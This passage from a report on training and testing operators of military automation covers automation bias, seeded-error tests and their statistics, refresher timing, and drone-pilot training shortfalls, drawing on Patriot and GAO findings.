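| Communication | Persuade a commander to delay a strike | Hand over a half-solved fault to the next shift |
| Legal and moral judgement | Decide whether to fire when a child appears 15 seconds before the deadline | Refuse to confirm a target from an old image |

Operators need to know how often the automation is right, what causes its mistakes and when those causes are likely. A crew could then trust the landing software in light wind, for example, and watch it more closely in turbulence. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which people coped with imperfect automation if someone had warned them how it would fail. But the researchers were not sure that even well-prepared operators could match their trust to the situation in combat. The cited research also suggests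 that automation that is right less than 75% of the time is worse than none.

The best evidence here for having operators practise with wrong advice is the 1993 flight simulator experiment. People caught far more of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but they encountered those failures during the task rather than in earlier training.

The mistakes in training also have to vary. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended training Patriot crews with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues warned that if trainers just repeated the accidents of 2003, crews would learn to recognise those accidents and little else. Hawley reported that the Army later added similar incidents to its training, but that crews still had trouble with unfamiliar situations.

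A takeover drill should start the way a real takeover does, with the operator busy doing something else. The examiner can time how long the operator takes to explain what is happening and how long the repair takes. To prepare operators for unforeseen faults, trainers can combine known faults or hide a reading that operators usually rely on.

Taking automation away gradually may not prepare people to work without it. Blitch describes experiments by Clegg and colleagues in which people learned to run a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. Automation helped at first, but the advantage faded as people gained skill. When the automation had come on by itself during training, people did worse once the researchers removed it, even when they reduced it in stages.

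To improve communication, airlines teach crew resource management, the practice of making good use of all available people, information and equipment. Hawley and colleagues recommend similar training for Patriot crews, reasoning mostly by analogy with airlines and air traffic control. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, US Navy researchers spent more than ten years on the problem and also concluded that ships should train whole crews as well as individuals. A good exercise gives one person a fact that the others lack, such as a glimpse of a child at the edge of the video, and tests whether it reaches the person who decides.

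CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, its shipborne air-defence system, and argues that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. If that is right, a good training course will do little to help a crew whose commander expects them to approve whatever the system proposes.

The evidence is thinnest for training in legal and moral judgement. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommendations that 49 specialists helped to write, calls for continuous training of everyone from policymakers to operators. Its definition of human agency includes being able to deliberate and decide in time. The recommendations are expert opinion and do not test whether such training works.

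Trainers also need a fair way to score these decisions. They could ask several experienced officers and military lawyers to judge each scenario independently beforehand. They could then score trainees on the scenarios where the experts agree and use the rest for discussion.

Trainees need to be allowed to fail in training exercises. Hawley and colleagues criticise courses that protect people from mistakes, because mistakes help them understand how a system works. They are equally critical of what they call free play, in which a crew works through a scenario without an expert watching, because the crew may practise its mistakes.

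### When to refresh a skill

The forgetting curve described earlier can help set the date of a refresher. Suppose an operator gets 90% of a recovery procedure right just after training, and the unit wants everyone to stay above 70%. The refresher is due when

0.9(1 + t)^(−b) = 0.7

t is about 1.3 months for a skill with b at 0.3 and about 11 months for one with b at 0.1. An annual refresher would be roughly on time for the skill with b at 0.1, but more than ten months late for the one with b at 0.3.

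Units have to measure how fast each skill fades. They could test a different group of operators at one, three and six months after the course, so that no one gains practice from an earlier test. Refresher training usually slows later forgetting, so the time between sessions can often increase.

Refresher training should make people do the task. Blitch summarises research in which people remembered far more after testing themselves than after rereading. Even a short period of manual work may help people monitor automation. In a later experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people who took over monitoring engine gauges for ten minutes in the middle of a session then caught more of the automation's errors than people who never took over. This fits Bainbridge's suggestion that operators have some hands-on control in every shift.

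Currency rules are usually much simpler. American civil rules require pilots who carry passengers to have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for small commercial drones, a pilot needs refresher training every two years, which can be an online course with no flying test. A better rule for satellite operators might require each operator to have recovered from an unfamiliar fault without help within a set number of months, which the unit would choose based on its own test results.

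### Course lengths and missed training

Hawley and colleagues compared how long people trained before doing similar jobs unsupervised. The figures are from 2006, and the US Army figures are estimates from people who knew the courses.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Army Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Army Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
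| American air traffic controller for traffic between airports | 28 to 40 months |

The Israeli figure includes at least 16 months of service in a unit and three months of general officer training. That leaves about 12 months of air-defence courses, still three times as long as the four-month course for an American officer. More than half of the American enlisted course covered maintenance. At the air traffic control academy, each student had roughly two instructors during practical work, one to coach and one to check skills.

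The researchers didn't claim that Israel or the FAA had found the right length for training, and longer training doesn't prove that crews make fewer mistakes. They cited estimates that expertise takes at least 5,000 or 10,000 hours of practice, depending on what counts as an expert. Given that gap, it makes more sense to train people until they reach a standard, as the researchers recommended, rather than for a set number of hours. According to Hawley, the Army still had not lengthened Patriot training much by 2017, and it moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

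Crews don't always get the training their service requires. C4ISRNET's *GAO warns of UAV training problems* (2015) reported on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. Only 35% of the Air Force's drone pilots had completed training for all their required missions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that this figure came from a sample of records in seven units. Pilots in all seven of GAO's focus groups said a shortage of pilots kept their units from training.

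Most pilots in the Army's drone units had not completed their basic training in the 2014 fiscal year. The Army didn't know how much training they had missed, because its unit readiness reports didn't require that information. Fox News' *US Army, Air Force need better drone training, report says* reports that Army pilots told auditors they lost training time to mowing lawns, cleaning and guard duty. GAO later noted that the Army's drones had a higher accident rate than its other aircraft, and that Army officials thought poor training had contributed. The aircraft also differ, so training may explain only part of the gap.

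These audits are too old to show how well crews train now, but they show why a course's official length can be misleading. Shephard Media's *USAF RPA training falls short* reports that the Air Force's drone course had grown from 49 training days to 83 by 2020, but the service still used the 49-day version to calculate how many instructors it needed. If that need grows in proportion to training days, the service was planning for only 59% of the necessary instructors. It was also short 332 pilots, or 20%. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, the Air Force says its operations and personnel offices jointly monitor how many drone pilots and sensor operators it recruits, trains and retains.

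The longer course suggests that automation doesn't always shorten training, though some designers want it to. *HADRON* (2024) describes a project to make military drones easier to use. It predicts that many soldiers will fly drones as one tool among several, and says that armed forces can't give them all extensive pilot training. The project offers varying levels of autonomy to suit their different skills.

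When software flies the drone, it is reasonable to cut training in steering. The Duke drone study even suggests that people who will only place waypoints may do better without a joystick course. But automated flight is a poor reason to cut training in judging targets, because it doesn't make civilians any easier to recognise. Suppose a 40-hour course includes 25 hours of steering, and better software cuts that to five. The army could halve the course, or use the 20 hours saved to teach soldiers what to do when the software is wrong.

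### Testing with seeded errors

To test whether an operator can catch a machine's mistakes, an examiner has to know which of the machine's answers are wrong. Examiners usually insert known mistakes, called seeded errors, into training or a test. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them.

The test needs two scores. The detection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the operator rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct suggestions that the operator rejects. Without the second score, an operator could get a perfect result by rejecting everything. Suppose a test contains 300 suggestions, 30 of them wrong. An operator who rejects 27 of the wrong ones and 54 of the 270 correct ones has a detection rate of 90% and a false-rejection rate of 20%.

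Examiners can learn more by recording the operator's judgement before showing the machine's advice. Suppose the machine gives wrong advice in 30 cases, and an operator judges 28 of them correctly alone but keeps to the correct answer in only 21 after seeing the advice. The operator misread the image in two of the nine cases they got wrong and gave way to the machine in the other seven. More practice with images might help with the misreadings, but the operator also needs practice in disagreeing with the software.

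Making operators answer before they see the software's answer may make them more careful than usual. If the real screen shows the software's answer from the start, part of the test should too.

### How many errors to seed

An operator who catches all five errors in a short test may have been lucky. To show a detection rate above 90%, the test has to be long enough that an operator with a rate of exactly 90% would rarely catch every error. If the errors are independent and equally hard, that operator's chance of catching all n is 0.9^n, which is about 0.052 for 28 errors and 0.047 for 29. An operator who catches all 29 has shown a detection rate above 90% with 95% confidence.

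This means that an operator with a detection rate of 90% or less would pass the test less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance the operator is good enough. An operator would have to catch 59 errors without missing any to show a rate above 95%, and 299 to show a rate above 99%.

Good operators can also fail a test that allows no misses. A longer test can allow one or two misses without making it easier for weak operators to pass.

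| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 90% | With 95% | With 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

The errors also have to cover the kinds of mistake that matter. If all 29 involve old images, the test doesn't measure whether the operator would notice that the software had labelled a tractor as a tank. To reach the same confidence about each of five kinds of mistake, the examiner would need 145 errors, 29 of each kind.

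Operators spend most of the test checking correct suggestions. If one suggestion in ten is wrong and each check takes three minutes, a test with 29 errors requires 290 checks, or 14.5 hours. If one in 100 is wrong, it takes 145 hours. Examiners will want to raise the error rate to save time, but people tend to find rare errors harder to catch than common ones. A short test with many errors may therefore overstate how well operators catch errors on shifts when few occur.

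One solution is to spread the test over a year. With one error in ten, that comes to about 24 checks a month. The result would be the operator's average performance over the year, which might hide a recent decline.

Anyone who mixes seeded errors with live work needs to make sure that a false target can't lead to a real strike. The system should remove the seeded target as soon as the reviewer answers, before it reaches anyone who could act on it. Until an army has shown that this works every time, it should keep seeded targets in a simulator.

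Operators also need tests of the whole job. Hawley and colleagues warned that a trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about how to fight an air battle. Several courses of action may work equally well, so an examiner who checks only for the expected steps may fail a good crew.

In *Determining Novice and Expert Status in Human–Automation Interaction Through Hidden Markov Models*, French, Cummings and colleagues (2024) explored whether software could recognise from the way operators work when they have become experts. Such software could spare operators training they no longer need. But a model that learns from experts' usual behaviour may misjudge someone who responds well to an unusual event, so relying on the model alone would be risky.

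### What happens after a failure

Hawley and colleagues report that Israeli Patriot operators had to take regular practical exams after they qualified, and that those who failed were automatically removed from alert duty. An automatic rule protects examiners from pressure from commanders who would rather keep a weak operator than leave a position unfilled.

The rule also removes some good operators by chance. Suppose 20 operators all have a true detection rate of 99%. About five of them would fail the 29-error test. On the 61-error test, which allows two misses, the unit could expect about one failure every second time it tested all 20. A unit with an automatic rule therefore needs a well-designed test and some spare operators. It should also respond to a failure with retraining rather than punishment, or people will look for ways to avoid the test.

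Retests have to use new cases, and the pass mark has to account for repeated attempts. According to Duke University's *Training Overview*, participants in its drone study could repeat the final practice flight until they passed. That makes sense for bringing everyone up to a standard before an experiment. But if an operator with a true detection rate of 90% gets three attempts at the 29-error test, the chance of passing at least once rises from under 5% to about 13%.

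### Artificial tests and gaming

Operators who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they would at four in the morning on an ordinary shift. Examiners can reduce this problem by not announcing tests and by holding some at the end of a long shift. But operators also know that a mistake in a test won't kill anyone, and examiners can't change that. A test score is therefore likely to be a better guide to whether an operator can spot an error than to whether the operator would challenge a commander over it.

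Operators also learn how the test works. Hawley and colleagues found that a scenario lost its value after about three uses with the same group, because crews recognised it and began playing to win. Operators can also learn to spot seeded errors, for example if the false images are slightly sharper than the real ones. Examiners need a large supply of cases, preferably based on mistakes the software has made, and should include some sessions with no errors. A rise in false rejections can indicate that operators are looking for seeded errors instead of judging targets.

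Commanders may be tempted to make a test easier when many of their operators are failing. Examiners from outside the unit would have less reason to do so. The results should also go to someone who can delay a deployment or send more instructors. The Army training records that were missing in 2014 could not be used this way.

### Training and testing in wartime

An army at war may not have time for a long course. Suppose a school has 100 places and runs for 50 weeks a year. It can produce 1,000 pilots with a five-week course or 500 with a ten-week course. Each pilot flies 100 missions, with one drone per mission. The success and error rates in this example are invented.

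| | Five-week course | Ten-week course |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 1,000 | 500 |
| Drones used | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Missions that hit the intended target | 30% | 45% |
| Intended targets hit | 30,000 | 22,500 |
| Missions that hit a wrong target | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong targets hit | 2,000 | 500 |

With the short course, the army hits more intended targets, but it uses twice as many drones and hits four times as many wrong targets. If the army has only 50,000 drones, the short-course pilots would hit 15,000 intended targets, compared with 22,500 for the better-trained pilots. Whether a longer course is worthwhile therefore depends partly on whether the army is shorter of pilots or drones, and on how much weight it gives to the people it hits by mistake.

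Testing takes less time than training. The 14.5-hour test would take up about 7% of a five-week, 40-hour-a-week course, and some of that time would also count as practice. If this is still too long, ten reviewers could share a test containing 30 errors. Each would check three errors and 27 correct suggestions, which would take an hour and a half.

If the reviewers catch all 30 errors, the group's average detection rate is probably above 90%. But a reviewer who catches only half the errors still has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three of theirs, so the group could pass with a very weak member. A commander who uses the shared test would still have to test each reviewer properly when there is time, starting with those who approve the most dangerous strikes.
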